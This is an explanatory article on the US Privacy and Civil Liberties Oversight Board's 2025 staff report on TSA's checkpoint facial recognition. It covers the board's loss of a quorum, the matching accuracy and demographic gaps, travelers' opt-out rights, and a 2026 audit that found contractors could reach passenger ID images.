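# The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's review of facial recognition at TSA airport checkpoints

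## What did the board review, and how does the checkpoint system work?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is an independent US federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. In June 2019 the board opened a review of facial recognition in aviation security. The review ended on May 9, 2025, with a staff report that covered only the airport checkpoints where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, screens air travelers. The board had only one member by then and could not vote. At that point, more than 250 airports had TSA cameras that compare travelers' faces with their identity documents.

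### The board and its powers

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, inside the Executive Office of the President, after the 9/11 Commission proposed such a body. A 2007 law made it a separate agency with two tasks. The board reviews the executive branch's actions against terrorism, weighing the need for them against privacy and civil liberties. It also advises officials on counterterrorism laws, regulations and policies as they draft them. Its remit covers TSA's identity checks because they are a counterterrorism measure, but it would not cover a police department's use of the same software to find a burglar.

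According to PCLOB's *Board Staff* web page, five members lead the board. The president nominates them, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party, and three members make a quorum.

Agencies do not have to follow the board's advice, so its influence depends on publicity and on whether agencies and lawmakers find its work persuasive. But its statute entitles it to access records and personnel from any part of the executive branch, as the federal trial court in Washington noted in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). That is far more access than an outside critic of TSA can get. The board must also tell Congress when an agency goes ahead with a proposal the board advised against.

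### The course of the review

In 2019, the board planned to review facial recognition across the whole journey, "from booking to baggage claim", which would have covered airlines and border officers as well as TSA. All five members began gathering facts that year by visiting the Las Vegas airport, where TSA was running a trial. After the visit, Adam Klein, then the board's chairman, described a fairly limited setup to FedScoop. The device compared a traveler's physical ID with a photo taken on the spot and had no internet connection. It was optional and open only to travelers in PreCheck, TSA's program of lighter screening for people it has vetted in advance.

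The review also included a visit to the Atlanta airport, two roundtables and several rounds of written questions to TSA, so much of the evidence came from the agency under review. This is normal for the board, which relies on its right to question agencies, but it meant the staff depended on how fully TSA answered.

The review narrowed over time to TSA's checkpoints. The staff report does not assess the facial recognition programs that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs for people entering and leaving the country. It discusses CBP only because TSA uses the agency's matching service for one program. The report also leaves out CLEAR, a private company that verifies the identity of paying members and takes them to the front of the checkpoint line, and digital IDs, such as driver's licenses stored on phones.

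The staff set aside some questions about the checkpoint itself for lack of evidence, including how well the devices and networks would withstand a cyberattack and whether TSA needed further rules on signs. The staff also reached no conclusion on opt-in consent, under which TSA would photograph only travelers who had actively agreed, instead of everyone who does not object. This last gap is the most significant, since much of the public argument over the program is about that choice.

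### Why it ended as a staff report

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members, according to The Record's *Democrat members of US surveillance watchdog fired after refusing to resign*. One was the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who had already been about to leave. The dismissals left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. The Record later reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, but its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

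In February 2025, a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* cited the board's facial recognition review as an example of a report it could not publish without a quorum. The report came out three months later under the names of the board's professional staff. A board spokesperson, quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), said such staff reports stem from rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

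The difference affects how much weight the report carries. On contested programs, the board's members have voted on recommendations and written separate statements where they disagreed, so readers could see which conclusions had support from both parties. Members held no such votes on the TSA report. This does little harm to its factual account, since staff do most of the fact finding anyway. But it weakens the recommendations, because an agency can more easily dismiss advice that no confirmed member has voted to endorse.

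Two of the dismissed members, the cybersecurity lawyer Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. The 2007 statute has no clause on removal, so the dispute was over what Congress had implied. Judge Reggie Walton of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled for them on May 21, 2025, twelve days after the staff report came out. He held that Congress had created an independent body whose members have implied protection against dismissal at the president's will, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Walton inferred this protection from the board's "structure and function". He ordered the board to treat the two as though they had never left. The government asked him to suspend the order because of the board's access to executive records and its role in advising the president,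 but he refused.

On paper this restored a quorum, but only for about six weeks. On July 1 the federal appeals court in Washington suspended Walton's order during the appeal. The D.C. Circuit (2025) relied on a recent Supreme Court order about two other agencies, in which the justices reasoned that the government risks more when a dismissed officer keeps exercising executive power than the officer risks by staying out of the job. The appeals judges saw no reason to weigh those risks differently for this board. On July 18 the full D.C. Circuit (2025) declined to reconsider.

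The law has since moved further against LeBlanc and Felten. According to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, the Supreme Court found that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, in a case about Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. The appeal over the privacy board was apparently still open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) argued for the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that an appeals panel was weighing the removal of members from two little-known government boards. To win, LeBlanc and Felten would probably have to show that a purely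 advisory board differs from the agencies the Supreme Court had in mind.

Williams was still the only member in April 2026, when the board published a report favorable to a contested surveillance law. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, called her a former Trump appointee and told people not to "fall for it", Nextgov reported. Williams had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. Wyden was not criticizing the facial recognition report, but his complaint shows the kind of doubt that anything the board issues without a quorum now faces.

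### One-to-one matching

Most travelers who encounter facial recognition at a TSA checkpoint do so through a CAT-2 device, the second generation of TSA's Credential Authentication Technology. The first generation only read identity documents. CAT-2 also has a camera and performs one-to-one matching, which means it compares a live photo of the traveler with the photo on their identity document.

The traveler or an officer first puts a driver's license or passport into a reader, which tests whether the document looks genuine and extracts the name and photo. The device also looks up whether that person is due to fly and what level of screening applies. A camera then takes the traveler's picture. Travelers can decline the photo and have an officer compare their face with the document instead.

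Software finds the face in each of the two pictures and converts it into a template, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train the software on large collections of photos until pictures of the same person tend to produce similar lists and pictures of different people tend to produce dissimilar ones. The individual numbers do not represent simple features such as the width of a nose. Many face recognition systems measure how close the two lists are by treating each as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions and calculating the angle between the arrows. A small angle gives a high similarity score.

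The system then compares the score with a threshold, a cutoff chosen in advance, and reports a match only if the score is at or above it. The officer sees the result and makes the decision. A failed match does not by itself keep anyone off a plane, because the officer can compare the face with the document and conclude that the software was wrong.

This kind of matching cannot detect a forged license that carries the traveler's own photo and another person's name, because the photo does show the traveler. The document check has to catch that fraud. Face matching helps catch a traveler who presents a genuine document that belongs to somebody else.

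### How the threshold trades one error for another

The software can make two kinds of error. A false positive matches photos of two different people, which can let an impostor through the checkpoint. A false negative fails to match two photos of the same person, so an honest traveler has to wait while an officer resolves the mismatch. No threshold removes both errors, because the similarity scores of honest travelers and impostors overlap. For example, a traveler can score lower against a bad photo of herself from ten years ago than against a recent photo of her sister.

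As a made-up example, suppose a device gives scores from 0 to 100. On one day, 10,000 travelers present their own documents and 10 present someone else's.

| Threshold | Honest travelers rejected (false negatives) | Impostors accepted (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 6 |
| 70 | 50 | 2 |
| 80 | 300 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 stops the last two impostors but sends another 250 honest people to an officer for a second look. Lowering it to 60 clears almost everyone quickly, including more than half of the impostors. The software cannot determine the right setting, which depends on how much delay is acceptable to catch an impostor.

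The example also shows why a failed match is weak evidence of fraud. At a threshold of 80, the device rejects 310 people, of whom 300 are honest. Impostors are so rare that even a small false negative rate causes the device to reject far more honest travelers than impostors. An officer who assumed that every rejected person was an impostor would be wrong about 97% of the time. But if officers learned to let every rejected person through, the device would serve no purpose.

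The table does not distinguish between groups of travelers. If the software tends to give lower scores to two photos of the same person when that person belongs to a particular group, a single threshold will wrongly reject people in that group more often, even though nobody intended it.

### One-to-many matching

One-to-many matching compares a live photo with a gallery of stored photos to identify the traveler. TSA uses it in Touchless ID, a program it runs with airlines for PreCheck travelers who opt in. The border agency does the matching in a cloud system called the Traveler Verification Service.

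Before a traveler reaches the airport, the border agency's service assembles a gallery of the enrolled travelers it expects, using photos the government already holds, such as those from passport applications. At the checkpoint, a camera takes the traveler's picture and sends it to the service, which turns it into a template and scores its similarity to every template in the gallery. If the best score reaches the threshold, the service returns that traveler's identity, and the officer can let the person proceed without showing a document. If no score reaches the threshold, the traveler shows an ID as usual.

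The threshold works as before, but every additional face in the gallery is another chance for a false positive. If the probability of a false positive in a single comparison is *p*, and the comparisons are independent, then a person who is not in a gallery of *N* faces will match somebody in it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% with 1,000 faces in the gallery and about 39% with 50,000. Real comparisons are not fully independent, since galleries can contain relatives, but the risk still rises with gallery size. The operator therefore has a reason to keep galleries small, for example by limiting them to people with a flight that day, and to set a stricter threshold than one-to-one matching needs.

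Touchless ID also requires stored government photos and a connection to another agency's system, whereas the device that Klein saw in Las Vegas could work offline with only the traveler's document.

### From trials to a national program

TSA began testing facial recognition in 2017. By April 2025 it had more than 2,100 CAT-2 devices at over 250 airports and offered one-to-many matching at 10 airports. It did not plan to reach full coverage until 2049. When the board's members began the review, the technology was an optional trial for a small class of travelers, but by the time the staff finished, ordinary passengers encountered it across the country.

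The board's staff criticized TSA for continuing to call the program a "pilot" after it had committed to national deployment. Agencies run pilots to decide whether to continue a program, so travelers or members of Congress who hear the word will reasonably assume that the decision is still open. The term is defensible for Touchless ID, which was still at only a handful of airports, but it doesn't seem to fit a program with more than 2,100 devices and a schedule that runs to 2049.

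The program's privacy paperwork also lagged. A privacy impact assessment is the public document in which a federal agency must state what personal data a system collects and how the agency protects it. TSA had published assessments for particular trials, but as of May 2025 it had not issued a comprehensive one for the program it was rolling out, and the staff faulted it for this. Travelers who wanted to know the rules had to piece them together from documents about separate trials and guess which still applied.

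## How accurate is the matching, and does it fail some groups more often?

In most government tests, the software TSA uses recognizes honest travelers more than 99% of the time when it has two usable photos to compare. The largest measured gaps between groups in recognizing honest travelers occur before that comparison, when a device checks a document or tries to find a face in the camera's picture. Much less is known about how well the system stops impostors.

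### Laboratory tests of the software

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement standards, continually evaluates face recognition software. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on large sets of stored photos. PCLOB's staff report, *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), draws on the results for TSA's two suppliers.

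IDEMIA supplies the one-to-one algorithm in the CAT-2 devices. Its false negative rate in NIST's tests was between 0.18% and 0.77%, so it failed to recognize roughly 2 to 8 of every 1,000 people who were who they claimed to be. NEC supplies the one-to-many algorithm behind Touchless ID, and its false negative rate ranged from 0.07% to 4.4%. NIST measures a one-to-many rate by searching a gallery with new photos of people who are in it and counting how often the search fails to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. The NEC figures apply at a false positive rate of 0.3%, so about 3 in every 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery would return a false match.

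The highest figure in NEC's range is more than 60 times the lowest, probably in large part because some photos are much harder to match than others. False negatives depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people will capture their faces at an angle.

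NIST's tests cannot show how often these problems occur at a checkpoint. When NIST published a study of face recognition for air travel in 2021, Patrick Grother, one of its computer scientists, said, "We do not focus on cameras, which are an influential variable." NIST (2021) recommended that officials also test the equipment they use, in the place where they use it.

It is also hard to tell which of NIST's results apply to TSA, because NIST scores each submitted algorithm separately and the government has not disclosed which versions checkpoints use. Outside researchers therefore cannot look up the deployed software's error rate or find out whether an update changed it. There may be a security reason for withholding the version, since an attacker could practice against an identical copy, but TSA could still publish error rates for the software it runs.

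In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest one-to-many benchmark, including searches of a gallery of 12 million identities. TSA checkpoints use IDEMIA's software for one-to-one matching, which is a different task, so the ranking does not measure its accuracy there.

### Tests with volunteers

The DHS Science and Technology Directorate runs tests that come closer to checkpoint conditions, with volunteers using the equipment. A 2020 DHS test found a false negative rate of 3.8%. In a study DHS released in 2024, the system matched 99.4% of more than 1,600 volunteers and failed to match about ten.

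On these figures, the failure rate fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Better software could explain the drop, but so could a lower matching threshold. A fair comparison would hold the false positive rate constant and use similar photos and cameras.

The same caution applies when comparing a DHS rate with one from NIST, because a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Thresholds vary even within NIST's work on demographic differences. NIST measures false negatives at a threshold that allows one false positive in 100,000 comparisons overall, but measures differences in false positives at a threshold that allows three in 100,000.

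Even a low rate produces many failures at a national scale. The board's staff gave the example of a 0.2% false negative rate among 850 million travelers a year:

850,000,000 × 0.002 = 1,700,000 failed matches

That is about 4,700 a day, and each one goes to an officer. The total would be 5.1 million a year at the 0.6% failure rate in the later DHS study, and about 32 million at the 2020 rate. These totals assume that every traveler goes through facial recognition. The actual number is lower because some checkpoints lack the devices and some travelers decline the photo.

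### Where the gaps between groups arise

Before the software compares any faces, the document reader may reject an honest traveler's license, or the camera software may fail to find a face in the picture. The staff report gives figures for both problems and for matching.

| Step | Test | Failures in the worse-served group | Failures in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check (CAT-2) | DHS | 2.4% of Black volunteers | 0.5% of White volunteers |
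| Face capture (one-to-many) | DHS | 12% of people with darker skin | 3–6% of people with lighter skin |
| One-to-one matching | NIST | 0.21% in the worst-served group | 0.19% on average |

The gap between groups in NIST's matching results is small, at about 200 additional failures for every million travelers in the worst-served group. However, NIST groups people by region of birth for this measure and compares airport immigration photos with high-quality portraits, so the result may not carry over exactly to Black and White Americans who present driver's licenses.

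The gap was much larger in face capture. The one-to-many system captured the faces of 88% of people with darker skin and 94% to 97% of people with lighter skin, so it was two to four times as likely to miss people with darker skin. A better matching algorithm would not have helped the people it missed, because there was no captured face to compare.

Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* describes an analysis that DHS published in January 2025. DHS reported that face recognition for Touchless ID was more than 99% accurate, but capture worked only 93% of the time overall. According to the article, the problem lay in the software that checks whether a photo contains a face. For people with darker skin, the whole process could not have worked more than 88% of the time.

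Eric Hysen, a former chief information officer and chief AI officer of DHS, wrote when the analysis came out that the technology worked more than 99% of the time in "fully operational systems". That claim did not cover Touchless ID, which was still in its pilot phase. Hysen added that the department had acted quickly on the minor issues it found.

The document gap is harder to explain, because the reader checks whether a card is authentic, which should not depend on the holder's race. The volunteers' cards may have differed in condition or issuing state, or the software may have had trouble extracting some printed photos. Few people were involved, since 2.4% of the entire sample would have been only about 40 people. Still, the gap is large enough to justify a closer look, because a traveler whose license the machine rejects may be suspected of carrying a fake.

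### What the DHS study could detect

The staff reported that the later DHS study found no variation in matching between groups. DHS had designed the study to detect gaps of 5 percentage points or more, which is a large threshold for a system that fails 0.6% of the time. If matching failed for 2.6% of one group, that would be more than four times the average rate but a gap of only 2 points. The study is therefore good evidence against a very large gap in matching, but much weaker evidence against a 2-point gap.

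Nextgov reported that Black volunteers had the lowest face matching success rate in the January 2025 analysis, at 98%, a figure that seems to contradict the staff report. Nextgov also reported in the same article that results did not vary significantly by age, gender, race or skin tone. The analysis covered tests in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 volunteers, and was apparently the same study the staff used.

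The 98% may be a success rate for the whole CAT-2 process, including the document check. If the document reader rejected the documents of 2.4% of Black volunteers, at most 97.6% could have completed the process, which rounds to 98%. This explanation holds only if the software matched almost every Black volunteer whose document passed.

The 98% figure may instead be the rate for matching alone, as Nextgov's description suggests. Black volunteers would then have failed about 2% of the time, roughly three times the overall rate, and the gap would still have been well below 5 points. But if a quarter of the volunteers were Black, a 2% failure rate would mean about eight failures among them, out of only about ten in the whole study. DHS's analysts would probably have noticed such an uneven split, so the document check seems the better explanation.

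Whichever explanation is correct, Black volunteers needed an officer's help more often than others did. The explanation determines whether DHS should fix the document reader or the matching algorithm.

### Gaps in false positives

In a 2019 report on many companies' algorithms, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. With high-quality photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Better photography does not solve this problem, because an algorithm can still give higher similarity scores to two different people from a particular group. One possible cause is that the developer trained it on too few faces from that group.

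The staff report gives the ratio between the highest and lowest false positive rates as 5.36 in one place and 24 in another. They cannot both be correct for the same algorithm in the same test.

The confusion may have come from the several ratios NIST reports for each algorithm. Its table covers five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. One column divides the highest rate by the lowest. Others divide the highest rate by an average across all groups, such as the geometric mean, a type of average that suits ratios. So 24 could be the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, and 5.36 the ratio of the highest to an average. For comparison, a rate 24 times the lowest would be about 4.9 times the geometric mean of those two rates. The staff may also have taken the figures from different versions of the algorithm or the table. If both numbers describe the same results, the highest rate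 is at least five times the lowest, since an average cannot be below the lowest rate.

In one-to-one matching, a higher false match rate for some groups is mainly a security weakness. NIST compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which is sensible because an impostor would probably choose a similar person's document. If the software accepted 3 in 100,000 such pairs in a typical group and five times as many in the worst one, an impostor in the worst group would still have only about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being accepted with the document of a random person from that group. The chance would be higher with a document from a sibling or a carefully chosen lookalike.

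In one-to-many matching, a false positive can also mean that the system identifies an honest traveler as somebody else. NIST warns that demographic effects grow when both the gallery and the travelers being checked against it include many members of the affected group. For example, a search of 1,000 faces that normally has a 1% chance of a false match would have about a 9.5% chance if everyone involved belonged to a group with ten times the usual false positive rate per comparison. This assumes the search is a series of separate one-to-one comparisons. Some algorithms work differently, so NIST says their demographic effects need separate one-to-many tests.

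### The comparison with human officers

Without the software, an officer would compare the traveler's face with the document photo by eye, and people are often bad at this with strangers. In research that the board's staff cited, passport examiners scored from under 60% to about 95%. Guessing would score 50% in a test where half of the pairs matched. Supporters can therefore argue that a small software error rate is acceptable if it replaces a larger human one. They can make the same argument about bias, since officers may also find some groups' faces harder to compare.

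However, TSA has never compared officers with the software at a checkpoint, and the available percentages measure different things. The 99.4% in the DHS study is the share of volunteers whom the system correctly matched. A system that accepted everyone would score 100% on that measure and catch no impostors. Face-matching tests for people usually include pairs of photographs that do not match, so the scores also reflect how often people accept the wrong person. Officers at a checkpoint can also look at a live face from several angles and ask questions, which people comparing two photographs cannot do.

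The officer still makes the decision, so the most useful test would compare officers working alone with officers using CAT-2. An officer using the software might do better than either one alone, or officers might become less attentive because they expect the machine to catch impostors. They might also get used to overriding mismatches. The algorithm's accuracy rates in the laboratory can't show which of these happens.

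### The missing measure of security

TSA checks identity mainly to improve security, but the board's staff could not measure how much facial recognition helps. TSA has no count of the impostors the system has caught or missed. Missed impostors are hard to count in any security program because they go undetected, but a count of those caught would at least show whether the devices regularly find people with borrowed or stolen documents.

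TSA cannot use the number of failed matches to count the impostors it catches, because nearly all failed matches involve honest travelers. It would need to record how officers resolved each case. It could also send testers through with other people's documents, at checkpoints with and without CAT-2, and compare how many got through.

TSA and DHS already have some of the means to measure match accuracy. Their officials told Nextgov in January 2024 that they had conducted limited field tests of CAT-2 and that the Science and Technology Directorate analyzed match performance independently. The system does not normally store photos, but TSA can set it to log data for testing.

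In November 2024, a bipartisan group of senators asked the DHS Inspector General to examine the program, and an audit followed in 2026. According to Nextgov, the request concerned TSA's authority to use facial recognition and its handling of biometric data, which are separate questions from how many impostors the technology stops.

### Speed

The clearest practical benefit may be speed. The staff report gives a rate of 400 travelers an hour with the faster process and 180 with the slower one, or 9 seconds per person instead of 20.

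The higher figure probably does not apply to most travelers who encounter facial recognition. In the DHS tests, the CAT-2 process took an average of 23 seconds per person, or about 157 people an hour. All demographic groups were within a few seconds of that average. A rate of 400 an hour is more plausible for Touchless ID, where travelers who are successfully matched don't have to present a document. Travelers still have to show one if the camera fails to capture them, so the time savings would have been less reliable for people with darker skin. A faster identity check shortens the total wait only if bag and body screening can keep up.

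## Can travelers refuse, and what happens to their data?

Travelers can decline the face photo at a TSA checkpoint, but no statute guarantees that choice, and DHS has left it unclear whether the policy allowing it still applies. TSA normally deletes travelers' photos quickly, and a 2026 audit supported this. But the audit also found that a vendor could copy images of passports and driver's licenses without TSA's knowledge.

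### Opting out and opting in

Travelers who don't want their photo taken at a CAT-2 desk have to tell the officer, often with a line of people waiting behind them. Touchless ID, by contrast, requires travelers to opt in through an airline's app.

| | CAT-2 (one-to-one) | Touchless ID (one-to-many) |
|---|---|---|
| How to refuse | Tell the officer at the desk | Do not enroll |
| Comparison photo | The one on the traveler's document | One the government already holds |
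| Normal deletion of the live photo | Within seconds | Within 24 hours |

Agreeing to Touchless ID is better evidence that a traveler wants facial recognition than not objecting at a CAT-2 desk. Someone enrolling through an app can read the terms at home and take a day to decide. The CAT-2 process takes only about 23 seconds, so a traveler who first learns about the choice from a sign beside the camera has very little time to make it.

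A traveler who stays out of Touchless ID goes to an ordinary desk instead. If that desk has a CAT-2 device, which also uses a camera, the traveler has to decline again to avoid being photographed.

### A right that rests on department policy

Directive 026-11, the September 2023 DHS policy on face recognition, gives US citizens a right to opt out of most uses outside law enforcement. TSA lets travelers in general decline, but for foreign visitors that option seems to depend only on the agency's practice.

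A directive is much weaker protection than a statute because DHS can rescind it without Congress's approval, and people generally cannot sue to enforce an agency's internal policy.

In February 2025 DHS took the directive off its website. The removal alone did not repeal it, but DHS would not tell the board whether it still applied, even though the board has a statutory right to executive branch records. The directive's status was still unclear in May 2025, according to *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA's Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. DHS does not appear to have publicly clarified the status since then. As of December 2026, it is safer to treat the opt-out as something TSA currently allows than as a right travelers can count on.

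The directive also required the DHS chief privacy officer to conduct a privacy compliance review, which checks whether a program follows the department's privacy rules. The board's staff found that the officer had not done one for TSA's use of facial recognition. As EPIC noted, the staff added that TSA had not disclosed a schedule for such reviews or committed to sharing the results with oversight bodies. If the directive has lapsed, the review may no longer be required.

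TSA's statements differ on how long travelers will be able to refuse. In 2023 David Pekoske, then the agency's administrator, said it would eventually require biometrics. In 2025 TSA said it had no such plan. The later statement is better evidence of current policy, especially since Pekoske left office in January 2025. But TSA could still decide to require biometrics, and with the directive in doubt, little would prevent it from doing so.

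TSA has no obvious technical need to require the photo. Even a very accurate system fails to match some honest travelers, so officers must be able to check faces by eye anyway.

### How often travelers refuse

In a 2019 trial, roughly 23 of about 13,000 travelers (0.18%) opted out. This could mean that hardly anyone minds the photo, that few people knew they could refuse, or that travelers did not want to hold up the line. The opt-out rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

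At that rate, refusals probably would not overwhelm officers. If 0.18% of 850 million travelers declined each year, officers would have about 1.5 million more faces to check by eye, slightly fewer than the 1.7 million failed matches in the staff's example. The rate might rise if TSA told people about the choice more clearly, but even if it rose several times over, fewer than 1% of travelers would decline.

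Complaints are another imperfect measure. Between May 2023 and February 2024, travelers filed at least 97 complaints with TSA that mentioned facial recognition. That is about ten a month, very few compared with the number of people who fly. But TSA's complaint forms had no category for the technology, so the count depends on travelers mentioning it themselves. Travelers who believe the photo is mandatory also have no reason to complain that nobody offered an alternative. The program was also much smaller then, covering just 16 airports when a group of senators raised concerns in 2023, according to *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025).

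The board's staff did not survey signs across airports, so their report cannot show how many checkpoints have signs placed where travelers will learn in time that they can refuse.

### The Algorithmic Justice League survey

*Comply to Fly?*, published in July 2025, tried to fill this gap by surveying travelers. It comes from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group founded by Joy Buolamwini that campaigns against harmful uses of AI. The group put a questionnaire on its website and shared it through social media, email and newsletters. Hundreds of people reported on trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2, 2025. They answered set questions and could also describe what happened in their own words. The researchers tagged those descriptions by hand so that they could count them.

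Ninety-nine percent of respondents said no officer had told them they could opt out. Nearly three in four said they had received no notice about face scans. Many thought the photo was mandatory, and some said officers were hostile when they tried to refuse.

Other accounts of the survey word its results differently. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) said that 74% of respondents were unaware they could opt out. This is different from receiving no notice at the airport, since someone who received none could still know about the option from the news. The survey report's own wording is safer.

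The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) adds that half of the travelers did not report seeing signs. Only about a quarter said they had received notice, which is odd if the other half did see signs. Some may have seen a sign without counting it as notice, perhaps because they were already at the camera or because the sign did not make the choice clear. The two figures may also come from different questions.

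The survey's main weakness is that respondents chose to take part. People who follow an advocacy group critical of facial recognition are probably more suspicious of TSA than the average passenger, and those who had a bad experience have more reason to fill in a form. The campaign also told people about their right to opt out, so respondents may have been more likely than others to try it. The sample is also too small to compare airports, since even 900 responses would average fewer than ten per airport.

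These problems weaken some results more than others. Suppose officers tell 10% of travelers about the opt-out. For 99% of respondents to say they weren't told, travelers who weren't told would have to be 11 times as likely to respond as those who were. A bias that large is possible but seems unlikely, so the survey is fairly good evidence that officers rarely mention the choice. That doesn't necessarily break TSA's rules, since the agency relies mainly on signs to inform travelers.

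Self-selection could much more easily explain the result on notice. If half of all travelers received notice, the survey would still produce its figure if those who did not were only three times as likely to respond. The reports of hostility are the least reliable guide to how often it happens. They show that some travelers had trouble refusing, but a group that asks for accounts of bad treatment will receive them whether it happens once in a hundred refusals or once in ten thousand.

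TSA could cheaply run a better test by sending people through randomly selected checkpoints to record the signs, decline the photo and time what follows.

### What happens to a photo

In normal use, a CAT-2 device deletes the live photo within seconds of comparing it with the one on the document. Officials told Nextgov that the systems delete photos after making a match.

Touchless ID requires TSA to send the traveler's photo to the border agency's cloud service, which must delete it within 24 hours. Because photos can stay there longer than on a CAT-2 device, an intruder in the central service could find many travelers' photos at once, while an intruder in a single CAT-2 device should find almost none. The deletion limit covers only the new photo. The government keeps the passport picture used for comparison, which it already had before the traveler enrolled.

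TSA keeps data longer when it switches its systems into testing mode. This mode is useful because analysts need to see both pictures to tell whether a failed match involved an impostor or an honest traveler with an old photo. They also need the pictures from successful matches, because an impostor whom the software accepts is recorded as a success.

Critics want TSA to answer the open questions about accuracy and to avoid keeping travelers' photos, but collecting real checkpoint data, which would help with the first, means keeping some of those photos. Tests with paid volunteers avoid this problem but are less realistic. A reasonable compromise would be to use the data-collection mode at a few checkpoints for short periods, and to tell travelers before they reach the desk. Travelers need this notice because agreeing to a photo that is deleted within seconds is not agreeing to one that researchers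 will study later.

### The risk of wider use

The board's staff thought one-to-many matching would be easier to extend to other purposes than one-to-one matching. A CAT-2 device cannot pick a wanted person out of a crowd, but Touchless ID already has the camera, network connection and gallery-search software needed to do so. An operator could replace the gallery of enrolled travelers with one of people the police or immigration officers want to find. The search would not require people to hand over a document, and it could happen without their knowledge.

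At the checkpoint, such a search would mostly add information about people using someone else's identity, because travelers already identify themselves there and TSA looks up their names before letting them through. The change would be bigger if the government put cameras in parts of the airport where people do not show ID, or used the system outside airports.

A wider search would also produce many false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose TSA compared every traveler with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, using software strict enough to falsely match only one pair in 10 million. Each traveler would have about a 0.1% chance of a false match. With 850 million travelers a year, that is about 850,000 false alarms, or more than 2,300 a day. As with failed matches at the desk, nearly all of the people stopped would be innocent.

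Buolamwini and colleagues point out that no statute prevents TSA from expanding the program in this way. They also worry that the scans could gradually weaken Fourth Amendment protection, which since *Katz v. United States* (1967) has depended partly on whether a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If millions of people get used to face scans at airports, they may come to expect them in government buildings and elsewhere, and courts may then find less privacy to protect. This is a real weakness in the *Katz* test, but the outcome is not automatic, because the Supreme Court said in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that courts might need a different test if the government itself had conditioned people to expect less privacy.

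### The Inspector General's audit

The Inspector General's office had opened an audit of the program by early February 2025 (Bielby, 2025, *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology*). It published a summary in September 2026 and kept the detailed findings classified. The summary reports a "significant weakness" in how well the technology protects the privacy of passenger data, according to a post from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*).

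Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* that a vendor could access and extract pictures of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without TSA knowing. CaraComp's *TSA Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) says that a contractor could copy the images during repairs and that TSA could not confirm that anyone had erased the copies. It also says the auditors found that TSA deleted routine passenger photos promptly, as federal rules require. CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has an interest in how the public sees the technology, but its account of the vendor's access agrees with Kimery's.

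None of this shows that the contractor misused anyone's data. It shows that TSA had no reliable way to find out.

It is unclear how a repair worker could access these images if the devices delete photos within seconds. The devices may have treated document images differently from live photos, a fault may have interrupted deletion, or the contractor may have seen images while testing a device in use. The explanation matters because a few images left on a broken machine would be far less serious than a store of everything it had scanned.

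Document images are in some ways more sensitive than the face photos that dominate the public debate. A picture of a driver's license usually shows a name, date of birth, home address and license number along with the face, and a thief could do more with those details than with an unlabeled face photo.

Cope and Ladun describe the audit as having huge privacy implications for passengers who do not opt out. Passengers who opt out may also be affected, because a traveler who declines the live photo normally still has to put a document in the reader. If the contractor could copy document images from the device, those travelers were probably exposed too.

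The border agency, which is in the same department as TSA, provides a close precedent. Roll Call's *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says* (2020) described an earlier Inspector General's report on the agency's failure to protect 184,000 images of travelers' faces before a 2019 data breach. A subcontractor, Perceptics, had copied the images to its own network without the agency's permission, and hackers then broke into that network. Because the agency did not know about the copies, its own rules on storing photos could not protect them.

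### What the audit means for the staff's judgment

The board's staff had judged the checkpoint program's data risks to be limited. The audit supports part of their reasoning, which matters because they had relied heavily on TSA's own description of fast deletion, the program's main privacy safeguard. Auditors with access to the agency reached the same conclusion about routine photos.

But fast deletion limits the risk only if nobody copies the data first. The vendor problem therefore weakens the staff's overall judgment, though not their account of normal operation. It also makes the missing compliance review look more serious, because a review that examined contractors' access could have found the gap before the Inspector General did.

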